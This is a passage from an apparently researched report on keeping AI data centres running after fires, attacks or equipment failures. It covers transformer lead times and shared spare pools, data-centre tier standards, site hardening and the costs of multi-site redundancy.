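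Delivery times for chillers and coolant pumps are less certain, because these surveys cover electrical equipment. The main constraint on AI chips is a shortage of the high-bandwidth memory they need, which the International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, expects to last at least until the end of 2027. The war in the Gulf added to the strain on chip makers by cutting exports from Qatar, which had supplied about a third of the world's helium. Chip factories use helium for cooling. Operators can fly in chips from another site, though, which they can't do with transformers.

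### Why the waits are so long

Demand for transformers has grown much faster than production. Between 2019 and 2025, American demand grew by 116% for large power transformers and by 274% for transformers that connect power plants to the grid, according to Wood Mackenzie. Data centres contribute to the demand for electrical equipment. The supplier Hubbell's sales to them rose by more than 80% in a year, according to *Data center purchases of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025* (Penrod, 2026). Demand also surges after disasters. Wood Mackenzie found that average spending on transformers was 39% higher in the three months after a major storm than in the three months before, so the operator of a data centre damaged by a hurricane would be ordering replacements when demand is unusually high.

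Supply is slow to respond partly because few companies make the essential parts. Only one American company, Cleveland-Cliffs, makes the special steel for transformer cores, according to National Law Review. Quartz (2026) reports that the United States imports about 80% of its power transformers. Skilled assembly workers are scarce too, according to The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines*. Manufacturers usually build large transformers to order, for a particular voltage and site, so they seldom have a suitable one in stock.

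Trade policy can make repairs slower. American tariffs raise the price of imported transformers and push buyers towards the few domestic factories, while restrictions on Chinese equipment rule out some alternatives. According to the IEA, trade restrictions have also affected minerals for power electronics and the batteries that smooth AI's power demand. Export controls on chips are stricter still, so Yandex could not simply have ordered new A100s if it had lost its supercomputers.

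### The longest chain of work sets the date

Suppose a fire stops a 40 MW site that depends on a single 50 MVA transformer. Making the site safe takes two weeks, and inspecting it and placing orders takes three more. Five jobs can then run at the same time. The transformer and switchgear delivery times below are Wood Mackenzie's averages, and the other times and most of the costs are assumptions. The transformer's price is scaled up from Wood Mackenzie's price of $1.28 million for a 20 MVA unit.

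| Job | Weeks needed | Ready in week | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and foundations | 20 | 25 | $20 million |
| Servers | 30 | 35 | $200 million |
| Chillers | 44 | 49 | $10 million |
| Switchgear | 44 for delivery, 4 to install | 53 | $5 million |
| Transformer | 128 for delivery, 9 to install | 142 | $3 million |

Testing then takes six weeks, and restoring data and restarting takes two. The week in which the site returns is

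5 + max(20, 30, 44, 48, 137) + 8 = 150

The repair takes nearly three years, and the transformer that causes the delay accounts for just over 1% of the repair bill. If the fire had ruined twice as many servers, the bill would almost double, but the site would return to service in the same week as long as the new servers arrived in time.

Replacing a large transformer is much faster when the owner has a spare in stock. PJM's *Spare Equipment Philosophy for Bulk Electric System Facilities & Interfaces*, draft guidance for grid owners, sets a target of 30 to 60 days with a spare. A circuit breaker typically takes one to two weeks. These targets assume that the owner has planned the transport route or can get permits quickly, and that the failure has not damaged foundations or neighbouring equipment.

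In the example, the fire damaged the foundations, so the spare can't be installed until they are ready in week 25. Installation then takes nine weeks, the upper end of PJM's range.

| Available at once | Job that sets the date | Site returns in week |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Transformer | 150 |
| Transformer | Switchgear | 61 |
| Switchgear | Transformer | 150 |
| Transformer and switchgear | Chillers | 57 |
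| Transformer, switchgear and hired chillers | Servers | 43 |

The spare transformer shortens the repair by 89 weeks. Spare switchgear shortens it by another four weeks, but only if the site already has a spare transformer. An operator should therefore work out which job would finish last before deciding which spares to store.

A site larger than the one in this example usually has several transformers, so it could restart some of its computers while it waits for the last one. That would suit an inference service better than a training job that needs every chip. The example also treats each duration as certain, but a real repair will often be late even if each job is likely to finish on time. If four jobs each have an 80% chance of finishing on time, and their delays are independent, the chance that all four do is only 0.8⁴, or 41%.

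### What a spare is worth

Interest, storage and maintenance for a $3 million transformer might cost 10% of its price, or $300,000 a year. At the average American building cost that Jabbour cites, the 40 MW site cost about $468 million without its chips. If the owner pays 5% interest on that, 89 idle weeks cost about $40 million. The spare is then worth keeping if the yearly chance of needing it is above

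0.3 / 40 = 0.75%

or about once in 130 years. Counting the idle chips and the harm to users would lower that threshold. Being able to restart most of the site without the transformer would raise it.

PJM advises owners to consider floods, attacks and other events that could destroy both a spare and the original when they decide where to store the spare. It also recommends reviewing the transport plans for the largest equipment every five years.

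### Sharing spares

Owners can save money by sharing spare transformers. Suppose ten companies have ten similar transformers each, every transformer has a 1% chance of failing in a year, and a replacement takes 128 weeks. If each company keeps its own spare, they buy ten in total, and each company has about a 2.6% chance of a second failure before it can replace the spare. If they pool their spares, six are enough to reduce the chance of running out to about 1.3%.

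These figures apply when failures are independent, but a hurricane or a war can damage many members' equipment at once, when they need the pool most. Members therefore have to be spread over a wide area and have rules for deciding who can draw on the pool first.

The United States has four such programmes for the grid, which Edison Electric Institute's *Spare Equipment and Grid Resilience Programs* described in 2021.

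| Programme | Who can take part | When members can use it | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEP | Transmission owners | After an act of terrorism and a presidential declaration or grid security emergency | Members commit transformers under binding contracts |
| SpareConnect | Transmission and generation owners | In an emergency or unusual failure | Members find one another online and agree terms case by case |
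| Grid Assurance | Transmission owners | After attacks, earthquakes, severe weather and similar events | Subscribers pay a fee for stock in secure warehouses |
| RESTORE | Transmission owners | After a catastrophe or attack that cuts off customers or threatens the grid | Members buy and store spares, and must sell them to those affected |

None of these programmes is designed for data centres. They largely leave out commercial and industrial customers and smaller utilities, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *The Next Project Vault Should Protect America’s Power Grid*. In 2023 GAO, the US Congress's audit office, had already recommended that the Department of Energy plan how to include smaller utilities in sharing schemes.

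Even as a member, a data centre would benefit from the Spare Transformer Equipment Program (STEP) mainly when the damage is in the utility's part of the grid. STEP transformers have at least 69 kilovolts on their lower-voltage side, while a data centre's main transformer typically delivers 12 to 35 kilovolts.

Even grid owners may lack spares for some equipment. PJM, a grid operator, asked them in its *TPL-001-5 spare equipment strategy data request* (2026) to identify each item that would take a year or more to replace and that no spare strategy covered. Data-centre operators could usefully make a similar list of their own equipment.

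### Standard designs, contracts and temporary equipment

A spare is useful only if it fits. PJM advises owners to choose spare circuit breakers that work across their whole system, which means matching the control voltage and measuring equipment as well as the power rating. If these don't match, the wiring can take longer than moving the breaker. PJM's draft also lets grid owners charge customers for the spare and any special tools when those customers choose unusual equipment.

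Standard designs make spares interchangeable, but they also make it possible for one fault to affect every site. If all sites use the same chiller with the same settings, for example, a single fault can stop all the chillers. Operators can reduce this risk by standardising the dimensions and connections while buying from more than one manufacturer. This adds engineering costs and loses some of the discount for a single large order.

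Repair contracts mainly ensure that specialists are available. A manufacturer's representative usually supervises work on some types of switchgear, and a support contract can set how soon that person arrives. This is worth paying for if the site already has the parts, but it does little to shorten a 44-week wait for new switchgear unless the contract also reserves stock or a place in the factory's schedule.

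Temporary equipment can replace some of the lost capacity until repairs are finished. Grid owners use transformers, circuit breakers and batteries on trailers, and data centres can hire chillers and generators. But generators burn about 10,000 litres of diesel an hour to replace 40 MW of grid power. At a dollar a litre, that is $240,000 a day, so in less than two weeks the fuel would cost as much as the spare transformer. Hired generators therefore make more sense for one essential hall, or for the few weeks it takes to install a stored spare, than for a two-year wait.

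### Does the building boom help or hinder repairs?

A company that is building many data centres can divert equipment from them to repair a damaged one, though this delays the opening of a new site. If the company receives 20 suitable transformers a year, the next one arrives within about two and a half weeks on average. Grid owners already divert equipment on a smaller scale, and PJM expects them to take minor equipment from stock or from projects under construction.

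Delayed projects may be another source of replacement equipment. The Next Web cites analyses suggesting that up to half of planned American data-centre projects have been delayed or cancelled, partly because they lacked equipment or grid connections. Some of their owners presumably have switchgear or chillers in storage while they wait for a transformer. But nobody publishes a count of this stock, and most delayed projects will still need it.

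For an operator with one site, the boom mostly makes repairs slower. Large companies have reserved places in factories' schedules years in advance, and Knowledge at Wharton argues that latecomers will struggle to catch up however much they spend. A hospital group or government agency with its own small data centre is in the weakest position, because it has no regular deliveries of equipment and little influence over suppliers. The Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers* (2026) warns that strained supply of smaller transformers could affect recovery after disasters.

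New factories should eventually ease the transformer shortage. Companies have announced nearly $1.8 billion of investment in transformer production for North America since 2023, and the US Department of Energy plans a programme worth up to $375 million to strengthen domestic supply. Wood Mackenzie expects the American shortage of transformers for power plants to fall from more than 700 units in 2025 to 140 in 2030. But its analyst Ben Boucher told Quartz that supply constraints on transformers in general would persist well into the 2030s.

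Transformer manufacturers have been through slumps and have reason to fear that new factories will stand idle when the boom ends. Utility Dive reported that a US government advisory council therefore proposed a "virtual reserve" in 2024, in which the government would support demand for transformers and, when they were scarce, sell any it had bought. The reserve could also speed up repairs if its rules allowed quick sales to a single damaged site. If it sold only during national shortages, a data centre that burned down in an ordinary year would still have to wait for a manufacturer to build a transformer.

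## What can redundancy and hardening achieve at a single site?

If a fire destroys a switchboard, the operator may wait most of a year for a new one. How much computing the site loses meanwhile depends on whether a second switchboard can carry the load and whether the fire damaged that one too. Data-centre standards cover spare equipment in detail but are much looser about how far apart the units must be.

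### What the standards require

Three families of standards grade data centres from 1 to 4. The oldest is the Uptime Institute's Tier system, which dates from the mid-1990s. It defines the result a site must achieve and leaves the method to the designer (Uptime Institute, 2021). TIA-942, from the American standards body TIA, also covers cabling, fire protection and security. The third family consists of the European standard EN 50600 and its international counterpart, ISO/IEC 22237.

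The table compares their main requirements. The TIA-942 column draws on a summary by TIA (2024) and a description by the cable maker Belden. The last column follows the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Data Centre Facilities and Infrastructures* (2023), which adopts the text of ISO/IEC 22237-3 unchanged.

| Level | Uptime Institute Tier | TIA-942 rating | ISO/IEC 22237 class for power distribution |
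|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dedicated cooling, a UPS and a generator | One path, no spares, limited protection against physical events | One path |
| 2 | Adds spare units | One path with spare units | One path with spare units |
| 3 | Staff can shut down any part for maintenance while the computers run | The same, with better physical security | Two paths, so staff can repair one while the other runs |
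| 4 | No single equipment failure reaches the computers | A single fault causes no downtime | Two paths that withstand a single fault, except during maintenance |

Most data centres follow Tier III, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Understanding data center tier classifications*. They do so partly for safety, because staff can switch equipment off before they work on it. According to a table by the equipment maker Siemens, a Tier III site has a second path for both power and cooling, but only Tier IV requires continuous cooling and compartments that separate the paths. The coolant pumps at a Tier III site could therefore stop while the generators start, and chips on cold plates cannot go that long without coolant flow.

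A data centre's tier does not predict its downtime. The Uptime Institute stopped attaching expected downtime figures to its tiers in 2009, because how people run a site can matter as much as its design. Microsoft's Fairwater has no generators for its AI chips, so that part of the site would fall short of Tier I, yet Microsoft says it can achieve 99.99% availability.

When a standard involves an availability percentage, that percentage can be calculated in several ways. Bitkom's *Resilienz von Rechenzentrums-Infrastrukturen* (2025), a guide from Germany's digital industry association, explains that designers at levels 3 and 4 often aim for 99.999%, or about five minutes of downtime a year. That figure assumes ideal maintenance and repair. If the calculation includes maintenance shutdowns and the wait for parts and technicians, the same site may have an availability of 99.97%, or about 2.6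 hours of downtime a year.

Bitkom also warns that adding redundancy can make a site less reliable even as it improves availability. Suppose a single power path fails in 2% of years and takes 24 hours to repair. The operator adds a second path and an automatic switch between the two. If the switch fails in 3% of years, the yearly chance of an outage rises from 2% to about 3%. But if staff can bypass the switch in an hour, the expected downtime falls from 29 minutes a year to about two. A hospital would probably accept more frequent but shorter outages, while an operator whose equipment takes a day to restart after any interruption might not.

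### How a highly rated site can lose both supplies

A Class 3 site under ISO/IEC 22237-3 has two power paths, each able to carry the maximum load. If a breaker on path A fails, path B takes over, and staff can switch off either path for maintenance. The standard recommends separate fire compartments for the switchboards and UPS equipment of each path but does not require them, so a site can comply with both switchboards in one room. If that room burns, the site loses both paths.

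Class 4 requires the separate compartments and separate points of entry to the building for the incoming supplies. Keeping the supply routes at least 20 metres apart and putting batteries in their own compartment are only recommendations at every level. Fire compartments resist heat for a set time, but this does not mean they can withstand the pressure of an explosion, and two compartments may share a wall. ISO/IEC 22237-3 recommends that each supply's entrance survive an explosion in one transformer housing, but this is an equipment accident rather than an attack.

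The exception for maintenance in Class 4 is a smaller problem. Suppose staff take each path out of service for one week a year, and each path has a 5% chance of failing in a year. The chance that one fails while the other is out is 2/52 × 5%, or about 0.2% a year. If a room that holds both paths had a fire once in 200 years, the risk would be 0.5% a year, more than twice as large.

Tier IV has further exceptions. Traver (2020), in *Mission Related*, a presentation for the Uptime Institute, lists events that can still stop a Tier IV site:

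- somebody presses the emergency power-off switch, even by accident
- certain fire-suppression systems activate
- staff connect the computers to power incorrectly
- somebody sabotages the site

A Tier III facility is more exposed because the standard doesn't eliminate single points of failure. Parkovyi, the Kyiv data centre that closed after Russian strikes, had a Tier III certificate.

EN 50600 rates physical protection on a separate scale. TÜV NORD's *EN 50600 Data Center Standard* explains that each room gets protection classes against unauthorised access, intrusion, fire, and events such as flooding, dust and vibration. The owner must begin with a risk analysis that scores each event from 1 to 4 for probability and impact. This analysis determines the availability class, so a mistake in the analysis carries through to the design. TÜV NORD, which offers its own certification, points out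 that EN 50600 contains no official scheme for evaluating a site, so different assessors' verdicts are hard to compare.

Some large operators don't use these grades. AWS, for example, has chosen not to hold a certified tier level, which it says gives it more flexibility, and relies on separate availability zones instead. The risk then is that one event damages several zones, rather than several rooms. The strikes in the Gulf disabled two zones in each of two regions.

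### Where AI equipment outgrows the standards

*Aligning the AI High Performance Computing infrastructure with the ANSI/TIA-942 Ratings*, by Barry Elliott, a director of the TIA-942 training company Capitoline, describes physical features of AI hardware that don't fit the standard. An ordinary server has two power cords and can have two network routes, but each computing unit in a dense AI rack has one pipe bringing coolant in and one taking it out, all connected to a single manifold at the back. One twelve-rack system has 131,000 cable links, which leaves no room for duplicates. One manufacturer also calls for a filter change every 1,000 hours, or about every six weeks, which requires planned downtime that levels 3 and 4 of the standard are supposed to rule out.

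Elliott proposes treating the whole rack as a single computer. The building would supply it with duplicate power, coolant and outside network connections, but the rating would not cover anything inside the rack. This is a sensible boundary if software can move work to another rack. A synchronous training job would still stop when one rack lost its coolant, so its owner should not expect a level 4 building to give the job level 4 reliability. TIA has approved work on an addendum for AI sites, and European standards bodies were revising the power section of EN 50600 in 2026, according to ELOT's draft *prEN 50600-2-2* (2026).

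*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, surveys widely used security standards. Most of these are about protecting information, such as ISO/IEC 27001 and the catalogues of NIST, the US standards agency. The report considers sites that train the most advanced models and have one owner and one user. It concludes that the standards work well for the environments they were written for, but were not designed for AI training.

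Two of the gaps the Foundation found in the standards directly affect whether a site can keep running. One is the management network, which operators use to control servers, update firmware and assign work. If attackers take it over, the damage can cascade across the cluster. The other is checkpoints, each of which is also a portable copy of the model. The standards include too little guidance on protecting them from tampering or theft. The Foundation also found that operational technology, which includes power and cooling controls, becomes a more important target when the adversary is a state.

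It recommends starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and documenting where AI clusters need something different. NIST has since begun similar work. Its draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (July 2026) compares threats with existing protection and draws on experience with supercomputers. According to a law firm's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft carries out a request in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan for standards for high-security AI data centres.

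### The measures and their limits

Published prices for most site-level measures are scarce, so the table often gives the kind of expense instead of an amount.

| Measure | Failure it limits | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate routes and rooms | One fire, flood or digging accident cuts both supplies | Land, cable and duplicate rooms | Paths can still share controls or software |
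| Fire compartments | Fire spreads between rooms | Fire-rated walls, doors and cable seals | Walls only buy time, and people leave doors open |
| Separate battery rooms | A battery fire reaches switchgear or servers | Floor space and longer cables | No help with batteries inside racks |
| Smoke and water protection | Soot, leaks or firefighting water ruin working equipment | Detectors, drains and closable vents | Cooling with outside air needs large openings |
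| Independent cooling loops | One leak or pump fault stops a hall | 14–100% more cooling capacity | Each rack still has one inlet |
| Manual control | A failed controller keeps working machines off | Switches, labels and practice | Often too slow for liquid cooling |
| Trained staff | Errors, and slow restarts | About five salaries per round-the-clock post | No access during a fire or attack |
| Perimeter protection | Intruders and vehicles reach equipment | Part of a security budget that is often 5% of construction or less | Little effect on drones or insiders |
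| Blast-resistant or underground building | Fragments and nearby explosions | 5–7% of cost for walls and panels, much more underground | Outside supplies remain exposed |
| Counter-drone defence | Some drones reach the site | No public figure for a whole site | Some will get through |

### Separating power, batteries and people's decisions

Separation reduces common-cause failures but is the hardest measure to add later. An operator can install a third UPS in an existing building, whereas moving a switchroom requires new foundations, new cables and a shutdown.

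The Strasbourg fire is the clearest evidence that compartments help, since the building behind fire walls suffered less damage. But the fire began in the UPS as well as the batteries, so separating batteries from servers is not enough. The power electronics connected to the batteries also need their own compartment and extinguishing system.

Separation must also cover the small power supplies that the large ones depend on. ISO/IEC 22237-3 requires the controls of a backup supply to keep working when the main supply fails, but only recommends considering which sockets power its fuel pumps. After Hurricane Sandy, generators in Manhattan stopped because water had disabled their fuel pumps.

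An emergency switch can shut down a healthy site if someone presses it by mistake. The Bureau of Indian Standards text advises against using these switches and, where regulations require one, says it must have a cover that somebody has to lift. In Strasbourg, however, the lack of an accessible master switch delayed the firefighters. A reasonable compromise is to let staff isolate each building or compartment separately, including its batteries and generators, and to agree the sequence with the fire service. *Securing Data Centers* (Dunton, 2025), a guide from the American Security Industry Association, recommends planning access, radio links and limits on the use of water with the emergency services, and rehearsing with them.

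### Smoke and water

Fire protection has to save the equipment as well as the building. Bitkom's *Aktive Brandbekämpfungsanlagen für Rechenzentren* (2025) explains that EN 50600 prescribes active firefighting systems according to a room's protection class. Operators can choose among gas, water, aerosols, foam, and systems that keep the oxygen level too low for a fire. Gas does no water damage, but it barely cools a lithium battery, which can reignite. Water cools the battery but can ruin the servers. Brookings reports that fire-suppression systems released some of the water that damaged Amazon's sites in the Gulf.

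Ordinary leaks are easier to deal with. ISO/IEC 22237-3 requires drainage and leak monitoring wherever pipes run through rooms with electrical equipment, and it recommends sensors that show where the leak is. It also forbids placing the equipment under pipes, except those that cool the room or protect it from fire. Tenants need alarms from the whole building. The leak at Google's Paris site began in a part that Google didn't occupy, so sensors in Google's own rooms might not have detected it any sooner.

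Cooling a site with outside air is cheap but requires large openings, and in Strasbourg smoke travelled through them. Dampers that close automatically can block smoke, but they also stop the cooling, so the operator must be able to shut down the servers or cool them another way. Liquid cooling makes smoke protection easier because it needs much less moving air.

### Cooling loops, manual control and trained staff

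A building with several independent cooling loops can lose one without losing the rest. If it has *k* equal loops and must carry the full load with one out of service, it needs

k / (k − 1)

times the cooling capacity it uses. Two loops need 200%, four need 133% and eight need 114%. Dividing the system more finely is therefore cheaper in total capacity, but it adds pumps, valves and sensors that can fail. For one loop to take over from another, they also need connecting pipes, and an open connection can let contaminated coolant spread. Elliott recommends isolation valves at every junction so that staff can close off a damaged part while water still reaches most racks.

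The layout of the cooling loops should match how the training work is divided among the chips. Meta's fault-tolerant training method divides the chips into groups, and if each loop serves only one group, a leak stops that group while the others continue, whereas a leak can stop every group if each loop serves some chips in all of them.

Cooling loops also need pumps and controllers with protected power. Manual control is a cheap addition, and it would have prevented most of the delay in restoring cooling at the Google site in the Netherlands if staff had used it sooner. Manual control is too slow to protect chips that overheat in half a minute, so liquid-cooled sites need pumps that keep running when the controller fails, so that staff have time to take over.

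Training has the best support in outage data, though most of the data comes from the Uptime Institute, which sells assessments. The institute wrote in 2021 that human error accounted for more than 70% of downtime. In its survey of nearly 1,000 operators that year, more than 75% said their latest outage was preventable. The institute also found that builders had carried out more than 85% of designs incorrectly, so a spare path shown in the design may not work in the building. Its certification of a finished site therefore includes a test in which engineers cut the power.

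Staffing one post for all 168 hours of the week takes just over four people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for holidays and sickness. At $150,000 a year each, five people cost $750,000 a year, which is about 0.06% of the cost of building a 100 MW site at the American average of $11.7 million per megawatt. A few more trained people at night would be among the cheapest measures on the list, provided they have procedures for deciding which machine to restart first.

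### Walls, fences and building underground

Dunton reports that operators often spend 5% or less of the construction budget on physical security, and that major companies building at scale sometimes spend under 1%. For a 500 MW site at the average cost, 5% is about $290 million and 1% about $60 million. The guide comes from a trade association whose members sell security equipment and would benefit from larger budgets. But many of its examples are mistakes that more money alone wouldn't fix, such as mounting cameras meant to recognise faces 18 feet (5.5 metres) up. Some perimeter systems weren't working when the data centre opened. Large campuses also open one hall while the one next door is still being built, so construction workers and deliveries pass close to running equipment.

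Fences and access controls help against intruders and arsonists, who account for most recorded sabotage outside war zones, but they have little effect on drones.

Walls and panels can limit damage from fragments and nearby explosions. In *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues report an estimate that perimeter walls and server protection would amount to 5–7% of a site's cost. The estimate comes from Integrated Security Systems, which sells blast-proof panels, and excludes underground construction and air defence. For a 500 MW site built at the average American cost, it would be about $290–410 million.

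At 6%, the cost is about $350 million. If the chips cost twice as much as the building, the whole site is worth about $17.5 billion. The protection then pays for itself if it lowers the chance of losing the entire site, over the site's lifetime, by more than

0.35 / 17.5 = 2 percentage points

That could be realistic near a war. In a country at peace it is much harder to justify, at least as protection against attack.

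Earth and rock provide much stronger protection than panels. Companies in the United States, China and Europe have put data centres in disused mines, caves and Cold War bunkers. The Swedish internet company Bahnhof has run one in a former civil-defence bunker under Stockholm since 2008. In western Norway, the Lefdal Mine Datacenter occupies a former mineral mine and uses cold fjord water for cooling. Norway's supercomputer Olivia, which researchers use for AI and other work, has run there since 2025.

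These sites show that large computers can work underground. None is known to have come under military attack, so their record doesn't show how well a service would survive one. Rock protects the racks, but electricity and data still have to come in and heat has to go out. A flood or fire is also harder to deal with when there are few entrances. Operators usually reuse an existing space and often have cold water nearby. A company that had to excavate room for hundreds of megawatts in a hot country would face very different costs.

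### The UAE's revised AI campus

The United Arab Emirates is considering most of these measures at once. Its original plan was a single campus of 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi with 5,000 MW of capacity. After the Iranian strikes, officials began to revise it, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, which cites six unnamed people. They described these likely or possible changes:

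- a network of data centres across the country instead of one campus
- some facilities underground, and those with the most sensitive data inside mountains
- blast-resistant concrete, with more backup power and cooling
- air defences, including interceptors and electronic jamming

The first phase, a 1,000 MW cluster costing $30 billion, would go ahead with some modifications. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, replied that work was progressing as planned and the project's details were under continuous review. Reuters couldn't establish how close the government was to a final plan, or how the changes would affect costs and timing.

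The plan is informative about hardening mainly because its first item is to divide the campus, which officials would have less reason to do if they believed that concrete and interceptors could make one site safe. Dividing it also makes hardening more expensive. Ten square sites would have about 64 km of perimeter, compared with about 20 km for a single site of the same total area, and each would need its own guards and backup equipment. The government would probably have to choose which sites to protect most heavily, and its reported interest in using mountains for military data suggests that it is already thinking this way.

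Nobody can yet say whether the design works. Reuters describes intentions, and no attack has tested a finished building.

### Is partial protection worth having?

Brookings doubts that hardening can be relied on in a war. It says reinforced buildings, underground facilities, jamming and air defence are available but costly, and may not reliably protect a site against sustained swarms of cheap drones or the loss of the power infrastructure it depends on.

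Arithmetic supports the doubt about drones. If a defence has a 90% chance of stopping each drone, independently of the others, its chance of stopping all ten in a group is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Over a long campaign, some will almost certainly get through. Other weapons are even harder to keep out. Fattah and colleagues report that satellite images in July showed damage to two Amazon data centres in Bahrain after Iran claimed to have hit them with missiles.

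Air defence can cause damage through falling debris, and jamming can disrupt the site's own radio links. In most countries only the state may jam signals or shoot down aircraft, so a private operator's protection depends on the government's priorities. Air-defence equipment is also a military objective, so stationing it on a civilian campus puts a lawful target near the servers.

Partial protection can be worthwhile because the effects of separate measures multiply. Suppose a defence stops 90% of drones, and the site has four halls with separate power and cooling, so that a hit stops one hall instead of all four. Compared with an undefended site with shared systems, the defence alone would reduce the expected loss of computing per drone to 10%, and separating the halls alone would reduce it to 25%. Together they would reduce it to 2.5%. The calculation fails if the fire service has to cut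 power to the whole site, which is another reason to allow each hall to be isolated separately.

Partial protection also helps with events less severe than a direct hit. In Bahrain in March, a strike near a facility damaged it. Compartments, drains and separate routes also limit fires and leaks in peacetime, so they may pay for themselves even without an attack. Brookings' doubt applies fully to jammers, interceptors and heavy concrete, which do little for a site that nobody attacks.

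American proposals are modest compared with these costs. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for at least $500 billion of additional investment in AI computing by 2030 and $2 billion for cyber and physical defences. The defence sum is 0.4% of the computing sum. It could pay for better procedures, detectors and fences, but not for hardened buildings at every large site.

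### RAND's design protects secrets first

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a purpose-built facility that could run AI models safely even if the most capable states tried to steal or manipulate them. The design aims for Security Level 5, the highest of five levels in an earlier RAND report on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

The design divides the facility into strictly separate parts. Data passes between them through diodes, devices that physically restrict traffic to one direction, and engineers prove mathematically that the communication rules work as intended. The software is fixed and has only the features it needs. Few people can enter, and connections to the outside are limited. RAND says operators could build such a facility today with proven technology, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and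 pilot projects.

Information security traditionally aims for confidentiality, integrity and availability. RAND's architecture is meant to ensure the first two. A similar design, presented by Steve Comer of RAND and Young (2026) in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, gives up much of its availability. The slides describe a data centre secured against states, with no networking, minimal staff on site, and availability that is "delay-tolerant, intermittent".

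Some of these features would help keep the site running. Simple, fixed software has fewer ways to fail, and strict separation makes it harder for a cyberattack to spread. Other features would make outages longer, because engineers could not diagnose a fault remotely, and outside technicians and spare parts would have to pass strict controls. Extra copies of a model make recovery easier, but each is another copy that somebody could steal.

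This makes the design awkward for emergency response, because an ambulance service that needs an answer in seconds can't wait for an intermittent system. The design could suit overnight intelligence analysis, or an emergency service that has another way of working when the facility is down. A service that must be both secret and continuous would need at least two such sites, as well as the ordinary protection of power and cooling.

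### What to do first

The standards grade results and don't rank measures by value, so the order below is based on which measures limited damage in past accidents, what they cost, and how hard they are to add later. An off-site copy of essential data comes before all of them, because no building is certain to protect its contents.

Designers of a new site should first make the decisions that fix the shape of the building. Dunton warns that bringing in security specialists after the main engineering decisions guarantees avoidable compromises, and the Uptime Institute says design mistakes cost much less to correct before construction.

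1. Decide which services must keep running and which hazards matter, then choose the location and availability class.
2. Put the two power paths in separate fire compartments with separate routes, even at Class 3, where this is only a recommendation. Keep batteries and the electronics connected to them away from both the servers and each other.
3. Divide the cooling into independent loops that match the way the computers work together, with protected power for pumps and controllers.
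4. Install leak detection, drainage, smoke control and automatic extinguishing, and give firefighters a safe way to isolate each part.
5. Train the staff and cut the power in a full test before any critical service moves in.
6. Complete the perimeter before the first hall opens. Add blast protection or underground space only where the risk of attack justifies it, and air defence only with the government.

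An existing site has to begin with what it can change without closing.

1. Trace the supplies of every pump and controller, and test what happens when the grid fails. Put coolant pumps and controllers on a UPS if they lack one.
2. Write and rehearse procedures for manual restarts, with enough trained people on every shift.
3. Agree with the fire service how to turn off the power, batteries included, and how to avoid shutting down undamaged buildings.
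4. Repair fire doors and cable seals, and add leak sensors and extinguishing systems where they are missing.
5. Correct weaknesses in the fence, cameras and access controls.
6. Move batteries, switchboards or cable routes apart during the next major refurbishment. If the building can't accommodate this, spend the money on capacity at another site.

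## When does spreading compute over several sites keep a critical service running?

A second site keeps a service running only if it has the data, has enough free computers to do the work and does not fail for the same reason as the first. Guy's and St Thomas', a hospital trust in London, had planned for the data and the spare computers, but both of its data centres failed within hours of each other on a hot afternoon in July 2022.

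### Copies, standby and live services

Engineers use two numbers to describe what a service needs. The recovery time objective is the longest the service may be down. The recovery point objective is how much recent work it may lose, measured in time. If the recovery point objective is one hour, the operator must always be able to restore data no more than an hour old.

A service's recovery point and recovery time can differ widely. A hospital's prescribing system might need a recovery point of under a minute, because a nurse who can't see that a patient has just had a dose may give it again. Its recovery time could be half an hour if the wards have paper charts ready. An emergency telephone line stores little that a caller couldn't repeat, but it has to work again within seconds.

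AWS's *REL13-BP02 Use defined recovery strategies to meet the recovery objectives* (2022) sets out four arrangements, from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Arrangement | What the second site has | Recent work lost | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup and restore | Copies of the data | Hours | Up to 24 hours |
| Pilot light | A live copy of the data, with most servers off | Minutes | Tens of minutes |
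| Warm standby | A small working version of the whole service | Seconds | Minutes |
| Active-active | The full service, already handling users | Almost none | Potentially none |

These times are goals for well-designed services and assume that the second site can get enough servers. According to AWS's *Disaster recovery options in the cloud*, a pilot light can't answer requests until somebody turns the servers on, whereas a warm standby can answer some immediately.

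A critical service needs at least a copy of its data, and South Korea's government lost data in Daejeon because it had no copy. A continuously updated copy also repeats mistakes. One AWS database typically passes changes to another region in under a second, and it would pass on a mistaken deletion just as fast. Every arrangement in the table therefore also needs dated backups, so that data can be restored from before the mistake.

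A standby also has to work when the operator switches to it, a step called failover. BT, which connects emergency calls in the United Kingdom, had a standby platform when a network fault disrupted the service at 06:24 on 25 June 2023. The first attempt to switch failed because the instructions were poorly documented and the team did not know the process, according to Computer Weekly's *BT fined £17.5m for ‘catastrophic’ emergency network outage*. The failed attempt turned a partial fault into a total one. BT completed the switch at 08:50, nearly two and a half hours after the fault began. The regulator Ofcom found that the standby platform had too little capacity and too few functions for the demand BT could have expected, according to a decision quoted in UKAuthority's *Ofcom fines BT for emergency call handling failure*.

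BT's 999 call service returned to normal at 16:56. Nearly 14,000 call attempts had failed, according to Ofcom's *BT fined £17.5m for 999 call handling failures* (2024). That is an average of about 22 a minute. No building was damaged, but BT would have relied on the same instructions and platform after a fire.

In an active-active service, both sites are already working, so nobody has to start the second one if the first fails. The remaining site must still be able to carry the load of both.

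### How much capacity does the service need?

Suppose a service needs capacity *D* at its busiest, and its operator spreads it over *n* equal sites, each with capacity *c*. If *f* sites fail, the others can carry the load as long as

(n − f)c ≥ D

The smallest sites that satisfy this have a capacity of *D*/(*n* − *f*) each, so the total capacity is

nD/(n − f)

If a service needs compute capacity *D*, four equal sites need a total capacity of 1.33*D* to keep it running after losing one site, and 2*D* after losing two. In normal operation, the sites can be at most 75% busy in the first case and 50% busy in the second.

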